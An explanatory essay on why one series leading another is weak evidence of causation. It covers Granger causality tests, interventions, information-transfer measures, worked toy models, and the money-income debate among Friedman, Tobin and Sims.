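# Why temporal precedence is weak evidence of causation: Granger causality, intervention and measures of information transfer

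## Coming before, predicting and causing

Temporal precedence means that one event, or one series of measurements, regularly comes before another. People often use it as a guide to causes because causes ordinarily come before their effects, but many things that come first have no influence on what follows. A barometer falls before a storm, so reading it helps people forecast the storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. Economists, neuroscientists and engineers have built statistical methods that use time order to look for causes. How far to trust the results depends on how often prediction occurs without influence, or influence without prediction.

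Three claims are easy to run together here:

- X regularly comes before Y (temporal precedence).
- X's past improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past and the other included variables give (Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger).
- Changing X would change Y (an interventional effect).

*Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the stock example of a cock that crows before sunrise. Past sunrises are enough to predict the next one to the minute, so the crowing comes first but does not improve the forecast. The barometer does improve the forecast but has no effect on the weather. A cause can also fail to improve a forecast. Hoover (2006), in *Causality in Economics and Econometrics*, describes a helmsman in heavy seas who moves the rudder to cancel each wave exactly. The rudder turns the ship, but because the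 ship stays on course, a record of rudder positions does not help to predict its heading.

### Succession in Hume

Logicians use the name *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this") for the inference that one event caused another because it came first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of someone who credits a fall in unemployment to the abolition of a gasoline tax two quarters earlier, when new machinery or foreign demand may have caused it. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* describes the inference as a favourite of politicians and cites the orator Demades, who blamed the policy of Demosthenes for a war because the war came after it.

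Both examples involve a single sequence of events, and repetition might seem to solve the problem. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher whose account of causation is the starting point for most later writers, made regular succession part of his best-known definition. A cause, on this definition, is an object that precedes and touches another, where all objects like the first stand in the same relation to objects like the second. In *Of probability; and of the idea of cause and effect*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume also argued that causes must come before their effects. If any cause could be fully simultaneous with its effect, every cause would have to be, because a cause that existed for a moment without producing its effect would need something else to set it off. Whole chains of causes would then occur in a single instant. Hume did not rely heavily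 on this argument, and he denied outright that succession was enough, writing that one thing can touch and precede another without being considered its cause.

In Hume's account, as Hoover explains, time order supplies the direction of causation. Statistical association can't supply it because association is symmetric. If A raises the probability of B, so that P(B | A) > P(B), then P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). That inequality stays the same if A and B are swapped, so B also raises the probability of A. Something else is needed to determine which is the cause, and time order is the obvious candidate. But time order settles the direction only on the assumption that one causes the other, and it gives much less help in establishing whether that assumption is true.

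The philosopher Patrick Suppes addressed this difficulty in 1970 with a two-stage definition, described in the survey *Causality and probability*. An earlier event that raises the probability of a later one is a "prima facie" cause. It is a spurious cause if some still earlier event screens it off, meaning that once we know about the earliest event, knowing about the middle one doesn't change the probability of the last. For example, atmospheric pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm. Pressure is their common cause, or confounder, a variable that influences both and so makes them move together. The definition works well if someone has thought of the common cause and measured it. Hume, in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, includes the rule that causes come before their effects, but he also recommends "new experiments" to separate what matters in a situation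 from what merely accompanies it.

### Forecasts from past values

Most of the evidence about leads comes from time series. A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity at successive moments, such as a country's income each quarter or the voltage on an electrode each millisecond. Write Y(t) for the value at time t. The value k steps earlier, Y(t−k), is the series at lag k. An autoregression forecasts a series from its own lagged values, and one can add lagged values of a second series:

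Y(t+1) = a·Y(t) + b·X(t) + error.

The analyst fits the equation with the X term and without it, and compares the forecasts. Granger's definition of 1969 rests on this comparison.

One measure of the gain is the fall in forecast-error variance, which is the average squared error when the forecast is right on average. If the error variance is 4 using Y's own past and 3 after adding X's past, it has fallen by a quarter. Even if the coefficient b is large and precisely estimated, and the forecast works year after year, these results do not determine what would happen to Y if someone intervened to change X.

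### Seeing and setting

The conditional probability P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability that Y equals y among the cases where X happens to equal x. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, write P(Y = y | do(X = x)) for the probability that Y equals y if someone fixes X at x in every case. Conditioning on X selects some of the cases without changing anything in them, whereas an intervention sets X from outside, so X's usual causes no longer determine it. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, the intervention deletes every arrow that points into X and leaves the rest unchanged.

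Their example is ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because hot weather increases both. Closing every ice-cream shop removes the causal arrow from temperature to sales, but crime still responds to temperature. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the barometer. Moving the needle does not change the distribution of the weather, so P(weather | do(needle = high)) = P(weather).

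If the common cause Z is known and measured, passive data can still give the interventional answer. One compares cases within each value of Z and then averages over how common those values are:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z), summed over z.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply the formula to 700 patients whose sex influences both whether they take a drug and whether they recover. It gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone took the drug and 78.2% if nobody did, an interventional effect of five percentage points in the drug's favour. In the raw data, however, takers recovered less often than non-takers. The observed association can therefore have the opposite sign to the effect of intervening, and calculating that effect from observational data requires an assumption about which variables influence which. A randomised experiment needs no such adjustment, because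 chance decides who gets the drug and there is no arrow into X to delete.

### Measuring prediction in bits

Forecast-error variance suits quantities that vary along a scale and relations that are roughly straight lines. For heads and tails, or for relations of arbitrary shape, information theory offers a second yardstick. The entropy of Y measures how uncertain Y is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A two-headed coin has none, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

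Mutual information is the average reduction in that uncertainty from learning X: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y | X) is the average entropy of Y that remains once X is known. If someone flips a fair coin and writes the result on two slips of paper, reading one slip gives one bit of information about the other. If the slips record two separate flips, reading one gives zero bits. Like probability raising, mutual information is symmetric, so it does not indicate a direction between X and Y.

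Conditional mutual information is how many bits X gives about Y when a third variable W is already known:

I(X;Y | W) = H(Y | W) − H(Y | X, W).

If W is a third slip with the same flip written on it, the information X gives about Y drops from one bit to zero once W is known, because W already shows what Y is. Conditioning can also increase the information. Let X and W be separate flips, and let Y record whether they match. X alone gives no information about Y, but it gives a full bit to someone who already knows W.

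This becomes a measure of prediction when Y is the present of one series, W is that series' own past, and X is the past of another series. It then gives the predictive gain in bits, which is called transfer entropy.

### A hidden coin with two delays

A small machine shows how completely a perfect forecast can fail as a guide to intervention. At every step a fair coin Z lands afresh, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A lamp X copies the coin after one step, and a lamp Y copies it after two, so X(t) = Z(t−1) and Y(t) = Z(t−2). Neither lamp has any connection to the other. One run might go like this:

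| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp X | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp Y | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X, held at 1 by hand from step 3 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y, while X is held | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An observer who sees only the lamps cannot use Y's own past to forecast Y, because each flip is independent of the earlier ones, so the uncertainty about Y(t) is one bit. But X(t−1) and Y(t) are copies of the same flip, so knowing X's last value removes all of that uncertainty. The gain is one bit, the most that any predictor of a two-valued variable can achieve. Without X, the best forecast of Y(t) is one half, which is always off by one half, so adding X reduces the error variance from 0.25 to 0. Y's past does not help to forecast X(t), because it holds only older flips. By every predictive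 standard, then, X drives Y and not the reverse.

Now someone takes hold of lamp X. The last two rows of the table show the result, which is that Y goes on copying the coin. In symbols,

P(Y(t) = 1 | X(t−1) = 1) = 1, while P(Y(t) = 1 | do(X(t−1) = 1)) = 1/2,

and forcing X to 0 gives 1/2 as well, so the interventional effect is nil. Sargsyan (2026), in *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models*, gives a computer-checked proof of the same inequality for a version without delays, where the hidden coin may have any bias p strictly between 0 and 1: seeing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, and setting X = 1 leaves its probability at p. One can also express the gap itself in bits. *Directed Information* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, to compare what one expects of Y after observing X with what one gets after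 setting it. For the lamps it comes to one bit, which is the whole of the predictive gain.

*A Brief Introduction to Temporality and Causality* (2010) gives a counterexample to the idea that raising an event's probability amounts to causing it. Seeing lightning raises the probability of hearing thunder but does not cause it, since a person who shut their eyes would still hear the thunder. The flash and the thunder come from the same electrical discharge, and the flash arrives first because light travels faster than sound.

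The effect also occurs when the copying is imperfect. *Causality Networks* (2014) gives the same structure with independent noise added to X and Y. If the hidden variable and both noises have variance 1, the forecast-error variance of Y is 2 using only Y's own past and 1.5 when X's past is added. Y's past does not improve the forecast of X.

The false link depends on the unequal delays. In simulations in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019), the standard Granger test behaved as it should for unlinked series when hidden inputs reached both at the same moment, but it found a false directed link when the inputs had a delay. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) proves, under its own assumptions, that a hidden common cause can mimic one-way causation only if it reaches the apparent effect later than the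 apparent cause. Its example is the price of milk, which affects the price of butter sooner than the price of cheese because cheese takes longer to make.

This requirement offers some reassurance to users of predictive methods. *Causality Networks* cites work reporting that hidden common causes in physical systems more often produce an apparent two-way relation than a clean one-way lead. However, two processes probably respond to the same source at different speeds more often than at exactly the same speed.

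### What makes evidence weak

Suppose someone rewires the machine so that lamp Y now copies lamp X one step later, while X still copies the coin. For the same coin flips, the new machine produces the same sequences as the old one, so neither a longer record nor a view of the coin would help to tell them apart. Only an intervention on X can distinguish the two machines.

Bayes' theorem puts this in general form. The probability of a hypothesis H after an observation E is P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E). Writing this out for H and for a rival R, and dividing one by the other, gives

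P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | R)] × [P(H) / P(R)].

An observation multiplies the odds of H against R by how much more likely it is under H than under R. An observation is weak evidence for a hypothesis when it is nearly as likely under the rivals, because the multiplier is then close to 1. For the two machines the multiplier is exactly 1, so the perfect forecast does not help tell them apart. When the copying is noisy, measuring the hidden variable Z strengthens the evidence, but more data on X and Y alone may not. If Z is a common cause, X adds nothing to a forecast of Y that already includes Z's past, whereas if Y responds to X itself, X still adds something.

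A lead is still some evidence that X causes Y, mainly because the lack of one would count against X as the cause. In *Time and Causality*, Davidson (2012) offers an intuitive definition on which A causes B if both are real, B would not be so without A, and A comes before B. If X reliably arrives after Y, it fails the last condition, which is strong evidence that X is not the cause. X meets that condition when it arrives first, but it would also arrive first if a common cause took longer to affect Y than to affect X. How much the lead should raise confidence that X drives Y therefore depends on how common such delays are in the field.

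## Granger's test and the words "temporally related"

Clive Granger, a British statistician who shared the 2003 Nobel prize in economics, came to his definition of causality while trying to interpret cross-spectra. The statistician John Tukey taught him to compute the cross-spectrum of two series at Princeton in 1959–60, as Granger (2010) recalls in *Autobiography*. A cross-spectrum splits both series into cycles of different lengths and gives, for each length, how closely the cycles in the two series match and how far one lags behind the other. The lags are fairly easy to interpret if only one series drives the other, but *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) describes them as "difficult or impossible to interpret" when each drives the other. Granger wanted to separate a two-way relation into two one-way relations, so he needed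 a definition of a one-way relation that people could check against data.

### From Wiener to Granger

Granger's test started from a 1956 paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. As Maziarz (2015) puts it in *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy*, Wiener considered two signals recorded at the same time and proposed to call the second causal to the first if the second signal's past allows a better prediction of the first than is possible without it. This version of the definition doesn't specify how to measure "better" or what other information the forecaster may use.

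Granger measured the quality of a forecast by its error variance, and he let the forecaster know everything. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous time step, and let U − X be the same information with the series X taken out. Write σ²(Y | U) for the error variance of the best forecast of Y from U. Then X causes Y if

σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U − X).

If the inequality also holds with X and Y exchanged, there is feedback between them. Granger also defined "instantaneous causality", in which the present value of X helps to predict the present value of Y. He suspected that many such cases were artefacts of infrequent recording, since an influence that takes a month will look simultaneous in quarterly data.

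The general definition gives the right answer for the barometer and for the two lamps because U already includes the air pressure and the hidden coin. But nobody has U, and Granger called it the "one completely unreal aspect" of his definitions. For practical use, he replaced it with a set D of series the analyst considers relevant. He also restricted the forecasts to linear ones, and he noted that comparing variances tests only how well one can predict the average value of Y. He therefore tested "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". Granger warned in the 1969 paper that if D omits a series that drives both X and Y, "spurious causality" may appear between them.

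One of Granger's examples shows how much the result depends on D. Suppose a series A drives Y one step later, and two instruments record A, each with its own random error. If D contains only Y and one of the instruments, that instrument counts as a cause of Y under Granger's definition. Granger says that neither instrument is a cause, and that the puzzle disappears once D includes A. He also wrote that neither would count as a cause if D contained both instruments, but this seems to be a slip. If A and all the errors are independent over time and have variance 1, the variance of the error in predicting Y is 2 using only Y's past, 1.5 with one instrument added and 1.33 with both, so each instrument still improves the prediction when the other is already included. The instruments add nothing further only when A is included, which lowers the variance to 1. Adding more indirect measurements of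 a common cause therefore reduces the spurious result without removing it.

The definition also has a problem that no choice of D can fix. If a series can be predicted exactly from its own past, nothing else can improve the forecast, so by this definition nothing else can cause it. The rotation of the Earth, for example, doesn't count as a cause of the sunrise. Granger acknowledged that this may seem contrary to common sense, but he found it difficult to think of a testable definition that would cover such cases.

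### The axioms of 1980

Granger returned to the subject in *Testing for Causality* (1980, reprinted in 2001), which begins with a thought experiment. Suppose X and Y are the only two variables in the universe, they are strongly correlated, and God tells you that X does not cause Y. The correlation might then persuade you that Y causes X. A correlation can therefore support a causal conclusion if you already know enough about the structure behind it. The rule that effects don't precede their causes supplies some of that knowledge. The example also assumes that there is no third variable, which you usually can't establish from a data set.

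Maziarz lists the three axioms of the 1980 paper:

- The past and present may cause the future, but the future cannot cause the past.
- The store of all knowledge at time n, written Ω(n), contains no redundant information. If other variables exactly determine some variable, the analyst leaves it out.
- Causal relations keep the same direction throughout time.

The second axiom prevents a trivial failure: if Ω held the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, removing either one would never worsen a forecast, so temperature could not count as a cause of anything. The third axiom is a substantial claim about the world that may not hold for economies.

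With these axioms in place, X causes Y if

P(Y(n+1) ∈ A | Ω(n)) ≠ P(Y(n+1) ∈ A | Ω(n) − X(n)) for some set of values A,

where X(n) stands for the whole history of X up to time n. The comparison is now between entire probability distributions, where the 1969 version compared only error variances. This matters if, for example, X determines how widely Y swings without changing its average. Knowing X would not help anyone guess whether Y will be above or below its average, so a linear test would find nothing, although changing X would make Y calmer or wilder. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, made a related point about discrete data, for which definitions based on linear prediction are inadequate. His replacement is conditional independence: X does not cause Y if Y is independent of X's past once Y's own past is known. That is the same as saying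 that the conditional mutual information between them is zero.

The universal definition is unusable in this form too, so Granger also defined a "prima facie" cause, a term borrowed from Patrick Suppes, which replaces Ω with the histories of X and Y alone. The practical version has been cited far more than the axioms. In *Revisiting causality using stochastics*, Koutsoyiannis, Onof and colleagues count about 27,000 citations of the 1969 paper and 2,300 of the 1980 one.

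### How the test works

Suppose an analyst has 100 usable observations of X and Y and decides to look two steps back. The first regression forecasts Y from its own past:

Y(t) = c + a₁·Y(t−1) + a₂·Y(t−2) + error.

The second adds the past of X:

Y(t) = c + a₁·Y(t−1) + a₂·Y(t−2) + b₁·X(t−1) + b₂·X(t−2) + error.

The computer fits each equation separately, choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. A residual is the difference between the actual value of Y and the value from the fitted equation. The null hypothesis is that X's past does not improve the prediction of Y, which means b₁ = b₂ = 0.

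Say the average squared residual is 1.00 in the first regression and 0.80 in the second, which makes the sums 100 and 80. Some improvement was certain to occur. The longer equation can always match the shorter one by setting b₁ and b₂ to zero, and even if X were pure noise, two extra coefficients would reduce the sum by about 2 on average. The F-statistic compares the improvement per added coefficient with the noise that remains:

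F = [(100 − 80) / 2] / [80 / (100 − 5)] = 10 / 0.842 ≈ 11.9.

The 2 is the number of added coefficients and the 5 is the total number in the longer equation. If X's past were irrelevant, F would typically be near 1 and would exceed 3.1 in only 5% of samples. A value of 11.9 or more would occur in about one sample in 40,000. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis and reports that X Granger-causes Y, then swaps the two series and repeats the test to look for feedback.

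F measures how hard it would be to get the result by chance. To measure the size of the improvement, researchers often use the logarithm of the variance ratio, here ln(1.00 / 0.80) ≈ 0.22, which is zero when X adds nothing. If the errors are normally distributed, half the base-2 logarithm of the same ratio gives the predictive gain in bits, about 0.16.

A larger improvement in the forecast can be less statistically significant than a smaller one, because F also depends on the number of observations. With 20 observations instead of 100, the same fall from 1.00 to 0.80 gives an F of only 1.9, which is not significant. With 10,000 observations, a fall from 1.000 to 0.999 gives an F of 5.0, which is significant at the 1% level although X has hardly improved the forecast.

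Neither number measures what would happen to Y if someone changed X. In the noisy version of the two lamps, including X's past reduces the error variance in predicting Y from 2 to 1.5. With 100 observations and two lags, those variances give an F of about 15.8. This is stronger evidence for Granger causality than in the worked example, even though changing X would have no effect on Y.

Standard software makes the test easy to run. The EViews manual page *Granger Causality* explains that this econometrics program runs the regressions for every possible pair in a group of series. Ten series make 90 ordered pairs, so at the 5% level one should expect four or five "causes" even if none of the series helps to predict any other. The page does warn that the test measures "precedence and information content" and doesn't by itself establish causality in the usual sense.

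The F-test uses the same observations to fit the equations and to compare them. In the 1980 paper Granger recommended the more demanding procedure of fitting the equations on one stretch of data and comparing their forecasts on later data, as he did with two colleagues in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* (Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee, 1980). An equation fitted to the accidents of one sample will usually forecast the next one badly. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive William John Granger*, a memoir for the British Academy, report that he was disappointed that others used his concept mainly for tests within a single sample. Forecasting new data protects against overfitting but not against a common cause, since a barometer will predict next year's weather as well as this year's without causing it.

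The results also depend on how the analyst prepares the data. The 1969 definitions cover only stationary series, whose average and variability stay the same over time, but most economic series drift. The statistician Udny Yule showed in 1926 that ordinary significance tests can be badly misleading for such series. Hendry and Teräsvirta note that a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate may indicate a connection between unrelated drifting series more than 70% of the time. Analysts can remove the drift by using period-to-period changes, but this also changes the test. Maziarz describes a study of national income and power consumption in South Korea in which one model showed no significant relation, while another, which allowed for a shared long-run trend, showed strong causality in both directions.

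### The argument over the word "cause"

Granger at first called his concept "causality". According to Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger*, other economists added his name to distinguish it from causality in the sense of control.

Granger also had doubts about the word "cause". In *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1977, p. 225), he and Paul Newbold wrote that it was possibly "too strong a term, or one too emotionally laden, to be used", in a passage that Leamer (1985) quotes in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*. They suggested that "a better term might be temporally related", but said in the same sentence that "since cause is such a simple term we shall continue to use it". It is therefore a mistake to cite the passage as evidence that Granger renamed his concept.

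By 1980 Granger was less apologetic. He wrote that he was free to use the term "provided I define what I personally mean by causation". He could replace it throughout with "oshkosh" or "snerd", but he did not see what anyone would gain. According to Maziarz's summary, he also argued that people share an understanding of everyday words such as "apple" and "fear", whereas a lecturer has to define "variance" or "cos x" before using them. Using "x³" to mean what everyone else calls "cos x" would annoy the students, he argued, but it would not be a logical mistake.

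The economist Edward Leamer compared this to Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice in *Through the Looking-Glass* that a word means just what he chooses it to mean. Leamer joked that if economists used language that way, they might as well call the concept "fool's causation", defining a fool as a friend of his in San Diego, where Granger taught. His serious suggestion was to call it "precedence". The tests establish whether one variable regularly precedes another after accounting for various other influences, and he thought this was only incidentally related to what most people mean by a cause.

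Granger is right that a stipulated definition can't be false. But unlike "snerd", "cause" is a word readers already understand, and they take it to imply that one can change an effect by changing its cause. A reader who sees "money causes income" in an article's title is likely to draw a conclusion about monetary policy that the definition does not support. Koutsoyiannis and colleagues think the test's name has misled many people into believing that it identifies real causes.

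"Precedence" is not an ideal replacement either, because Granger's test requires a gain in prediction as well as precedence. The cock's crow precedes the sunrise but fails the test. Two other proposed terms describe the test better, though neither has replaced the original: "incremental predictability", which Maziarz quotes from a 1979 paper by G. William Schwert, and "Granger prediction", which Koutsoyiannis and colleagues credit to a 2014 work by Cohen.

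Granger didn't defend everything that people did with his test. In his 2003 Nobel lecture, he said of the work that followed his definition, "Of course, many ridiculous papers appeared." He won the prize not for the test but for cointegration, a way of analysing series that share a long-run trend. In his autobiography, he described cointegration as "much less controversial" than causality.

### The case for Granger's definition

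The best argument for the definition is that economists needed one they could test, since they can seldom experiment on a national economy. When Granger wrote, the established alternative was to build a system of equations and assume, before looking at the data, which variables came from outside the system and which equations each variable could enter. Leamer preferred that approach in principle, but he conceded that economists chose their assumptions in a "whimsical way", and he sympathised with the complaint that many of them were incredible. Granger's test replaced some of these assumptions with a comparison between two forecasts. Anyone with the data can repeat the test, and the result can contradict what the person running it expected.

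Granger also claimed less for a positive result than many people who used his test did. In the 1986 edition of their book, he and Newbold wrote that a cause which passes the test "still remains prima facie", because it might fail if the analyst used different information. The 1980 paper recommends treating test results in a Bayesian way, as evidence that shifts an existing opinion. Suppose someone puts the odds that X causes Y at 1 to 4, and a significant result is three times as likely if X causes Y as if it doesn't. A significant result should then move the odds to 3 to 4, which still makes it more likely than not that X has no effect on Y.

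The definition is also explicit about the information behind a claim. If someone claims that X Granger-causes Y relative to a set D, a critic can name a missing variable, add it to D and run the test again. Many causal claims in economics are much less specific.

Leamer replied that someone still has to choose D. Granger's ideal was all the knowledge in the universe, but in practice economists use a handful of series. They would leave the money supply out of an equation for tomorrow's weather because they already believe it has no effect. Economists need such causal beliefs to choose the variables for the test, so the test can't replace them. Leamer's objection seems correct, and it limits the first argument for the definition more than the other two. But the test does require economists to state one important causal assumption openly, namely which variables are relevant.

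Much of the published work makes little use of this advantage. The econometrician David Hendry complains in *Granger Causality* (2017) that studies often claim evidence of causality from models with only two variables. In such models, D is explicit but almost certainly too small.

### The full process and the fitted model

Hendry's main contribution is to separate two claims that share a name. One is about the full process that generates the data, including every relevant variable. Let X be the series in question and let V be all the other variables together. X does not Granger-cause V if

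D(V(t) | past of V, past of X) = D(V(t) | past of V) at every time t,

where D(·) now stands for a probability distribution. The other claim is about a model that someone has fitted to a few of those variables, and it is that the lags of X are not significant in the model. Hendry calls this *empirical* Granger non-causality. Researchers test the second claim and often report the first, but neither implies the other.

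X can matter in the model even if it plays no part in the full process. Hendry gives the example of a variable that depends on a third series, which the model omits. If X is closely correlated with that series, X's past will act as a proxy for it and appear significant, as in the barometer example.

The reverse failure, in which X matters in the full process and appears irrelevant in the model, gets less attention. Imagine a house where the outdoor cold Z varies from hour to hour with variance 1. The furnace runs harder when it is colder, and the owner also adjusts it at random, so its output is X = Z + A, where A has variance 1. The indoor temperature an hour later is

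Y = X − 2Z + E,

where E is further noise with variance 1. More heat from the furnace makes the house warmer, degree for degree. Assume that all the noise is normal and that each hour is independent of the last. The error variance in forecasting Y is then 3 from its own past, and it is still 3 after adding the furnace's output. A high output is a sign of a cold hour, and the cold cancels the warmth that the furnace supplies. Someone who tested only these two series would find no Granger causality and might conclude that the furnace does nothing. With the outdoor temperature in the model, the error variance is 2 without the furnace and 1 with it.

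An influence can also escape the test because it acts too quickly. Leamer considers a market in which a government takes over the producers and sets the quantity they sell. A version of his model with simple numbers is

price(t) = −0.5·quantity(t) + 0.3·quantity(t−1) + u(t),

quantity(t) = 0.6·quantity(t−1) + v(t),

where u and v are unpredictable shocks. Substituting the second equation into the first gives price(t) = u(t) − 0.5·v(t). The past quantity has cancelled out, so it doesn't help to forecast the price. Yet if the government raises the quantity by one unit, the price falls by half a unit in the same period. The exact cancellation is contrived, but the problem doesn't depend on it. If each period's quantity is independent of the last and affects the price only within the period, past quantities are again useless for forecasting, and the government's control over the price is just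 as real.

In Leamer's model a positive result is more reliable than a negative one. If past quantities help predict the price, the quantity must affect the price, because the model contains no third variable that could produce the lead. This is close to Granger's thought experiment about a universe with two variables. Real data sets rarely rule out a third variable, and Hendry and Teräsvirta point out that adding variables can reverse a conclusion in either direction.

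Hendry lists ten areas of econometric modelling in which the empirical test still matters, whatever its merits as a test for causes. One is forecasting several steps ahead. Suppose a firm wants to project its sales for the next year under an assumed path for its prices. If past sales help to predict prices, the firm can't treat that path as given, because the sales it forecasts for March would alter the prices it has assumed for April. The test checks for this predictive feedback, which is what the forecaster needs to know about.

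Hendry raises a further difficulty for anyone who wants to change X. A change in how X is generated may alter the coefficients in the equation for Y, even if past values of X never helped to predict Y before the change. An analyst who treats those coefficients as fixed will miss this link. The direction of influence can also change, contrary to Granger's third axiom. Hendry's example is the history of exchange rates. Under the gold standard of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, movements of money between countries determined their interest rates. After currencies began to float, interest rates could affect the movements of money. A test on data spanning both periods would mix two causal structures, and its result might describe neither.

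## Money and national income

The first important application of Granger's test in economics concerned the causes of booms and recessions. Keynesians, the followers of John Maynard Keynes, attributed them mainly to changes in spending, such as business investment, while monetarists, led by Milton Friedman, pointed mainly to changes in the money supply, which consists of cash and bank deposits. Monetarists thought the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could greatly reduce the swings by keeping the money supply growing at a steady rate.

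Friedman and Anna Schwartz set out the historical evidence in the book *A Monetary History of the United States, 1867–1960* and the article *Money and Business Cycles*, both published in 1963. In *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects*, Sims (2011) recounts that they showed that money growth had moved closely with prices and output over long periods and had tended to change before income did. In their most famous case, the Great Depression, the money supply fell sharply between 1929 and 1933, and they argued that the Federal Reserve could have stopped the fall and made the slump much milder.

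The Keynesian economist Nicholas Kaldor mocked the argument from timing. The money supply surges every December, and HET Website's *The Money-Income Causality Debate* attributes to him the remark, "At last, I have discovered the cause of Christmas!" He argued that a central bank may supply whatever amount of money people want, for example to keep interest rates stable. When demand picks up, the money supply can then grow at once while output takes a few months to catch up, so money would lead output without causing it.

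### Tobin's two models

James Tobin, a Keynesian at Yale, formalized this suspicion in *Money and Income* (1969). He compared an "ultra-Keynesian" model, in which money has no effect on anything, with a model built on Friedman's theory, in which money drives the business cycle, and worked out which leads and lags an observer would see in each.

In the ultra-Keynesian model, the central bank supplies as much money as people want to hold. Cagan (1989), in *Money-Income Causality*, explains why money leads income in this model. People want more money when they have more income to spend or more financial wealth. In a boom, tax revenue rises and the government borrows less, so it issues fewer bonds. Tobin assumed that this outweighs the extra bonds that companies issue to pay for investment. The public's wealth therefore falls behind its trend during a boom, and the demand for money turns down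 before income does.

A stripped-down version with a smooth four-year cycle makes the timing visible. Let y be income, w wealth and m money, each measured as a deviation from its trend. Suppose that wealth grows slowly when income is high, and that money depends equally on both:

y = sin t, dw/dt = −sin t, so w = cos t and m = y + w = sin t + cos t.

Wealth peaks a year before income, because it starts to fall behind as soon as income rises above its trend. Money peaks six months before income. Its growth rate peaks 18 months before income, because the growth rate of any smooth cycle peaks a quarter of a cycle before its level.

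In the Friedman model, the amount of money people want depends on their permanent income, roughly the income they expect over the long run, which they judge from past years. If the central bank creates 1% more money, permanent income has to rise by 1% before people are willing to hold it. Permanent income responds slowly, so current income has to jump by much more than 1%. The effect is large and almost immediate. If permanent income closes the gap with current income at a rate of 40% a year, a four-year cycle in money gives the second row of this table:

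| Stripped-down model | Peak in money growth | Peak in the money stock |
|---|---|---|
| Money has no effect on income | 18 months before income | 6 months before income |
| Money drives income | 2 months before income | 10 months after income |

The exact months depend on the numbers chosen for the example, but Tobin's comparison gave the same result. At a 1969 conference on Nantucket, he said that the ultra-Keynesian world "superficially looks much more like money causing income" than the world in which money does cause income. He added that the leads and lags in the ultra-Keynesian world coincided precisely with those Friedman and Schwartz had found in the data, while those implied by their own theory did not.

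### Friedman's reply

Tobin and Friedman debated the paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 1970. Hammond (1996) writes in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc* that the exchange partly repeated an argument Friedman had ten years earlier with the economist Culbertson, who was not a Keynesian.

According to Tobin's remarks at the Nantucket conference, Friedman had replied that he knew better than to treat timing as evidence of causation. Tobin answered that readers could then regard the many pages about timing as "descriptive but irrelevant detail".

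Friedman also criticized the ultra-Keynesian model. Money's lead over income in the model depends on an unusual demand for money, in which falling wealth has a larger effect than rising income. In the simplified version, removing wealth from the demand for money leaves m = y, so money and income peak together. Cagan adds that government deficits were small for most of American history, so the mechanism would usually have been too weak to produce a lead.

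This is a good objection to the model as a description of the United States, but a weaker defence of the timing evidence, because Kaldor's mechanism produces a lead without any unusual assumptions about wealth. The Friedman model also does not easily explain the long leads in the data. Cagan answers that the demand for money probably depends on more than permanent income and adjusts with a delay. That is plausible, but if both sides can adjust their models to fit a long lead, the lead is little help in choosing between them.

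Cagan, who had worked on the same historical questions as Friedman and Schwartz, thought the variety of the episodes was better evidence. Money changed for different reasons in different periods, yet severe falls in money and business activity kept occurring together. In 1914, for example, the United States had a banking panic, but a 1908 law allowed banks to issue emergency notes. The money supply did not fall much, and no severe contraction followed. One episode can't settle the matter, but this one is more informative than another case of money changing before business activity, because the law kept money from falling when a panic might otherwise have reduced it.

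### Sims's tests of 1972 and 1980

In 1972 Christopher Sims tested whether the money supply merely followed income. Monetarists explained current income with current and past money. Sims reasoned that if income also affected money, future money should help explain current income too, because next quarter's money would partly reflect this quarter's income. He found that future money did not help. Econlib's *Biography of Christopher Sims* quotes his conclusion that the postwar US data agreed with one-way causation from money to income and rejected one-way causation from income to money.

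This seemed to support the monetarists, but in 1978 the economist Mehra reversed the equation, using income and interest rates to explain money, and it passed the same kind of test. Sims concluded that the only way to reconcile the two results was to study the variables together in a vector autoregression, which forecasts each variable from the past values of all of them.

Sims (1980), in *Comparison of Interwar and Postwar Business Cycles*, applied this method to monthly data on production, prices and money. With these series, money Granger-caused production both between the wars and after the Second World War, and unexpected changes in money accounted for a substantial share of the variation in production. Sims then added a short-term interest rate and found that, in the postwar data, the central role of money "evaporates", in the words of his abstract.

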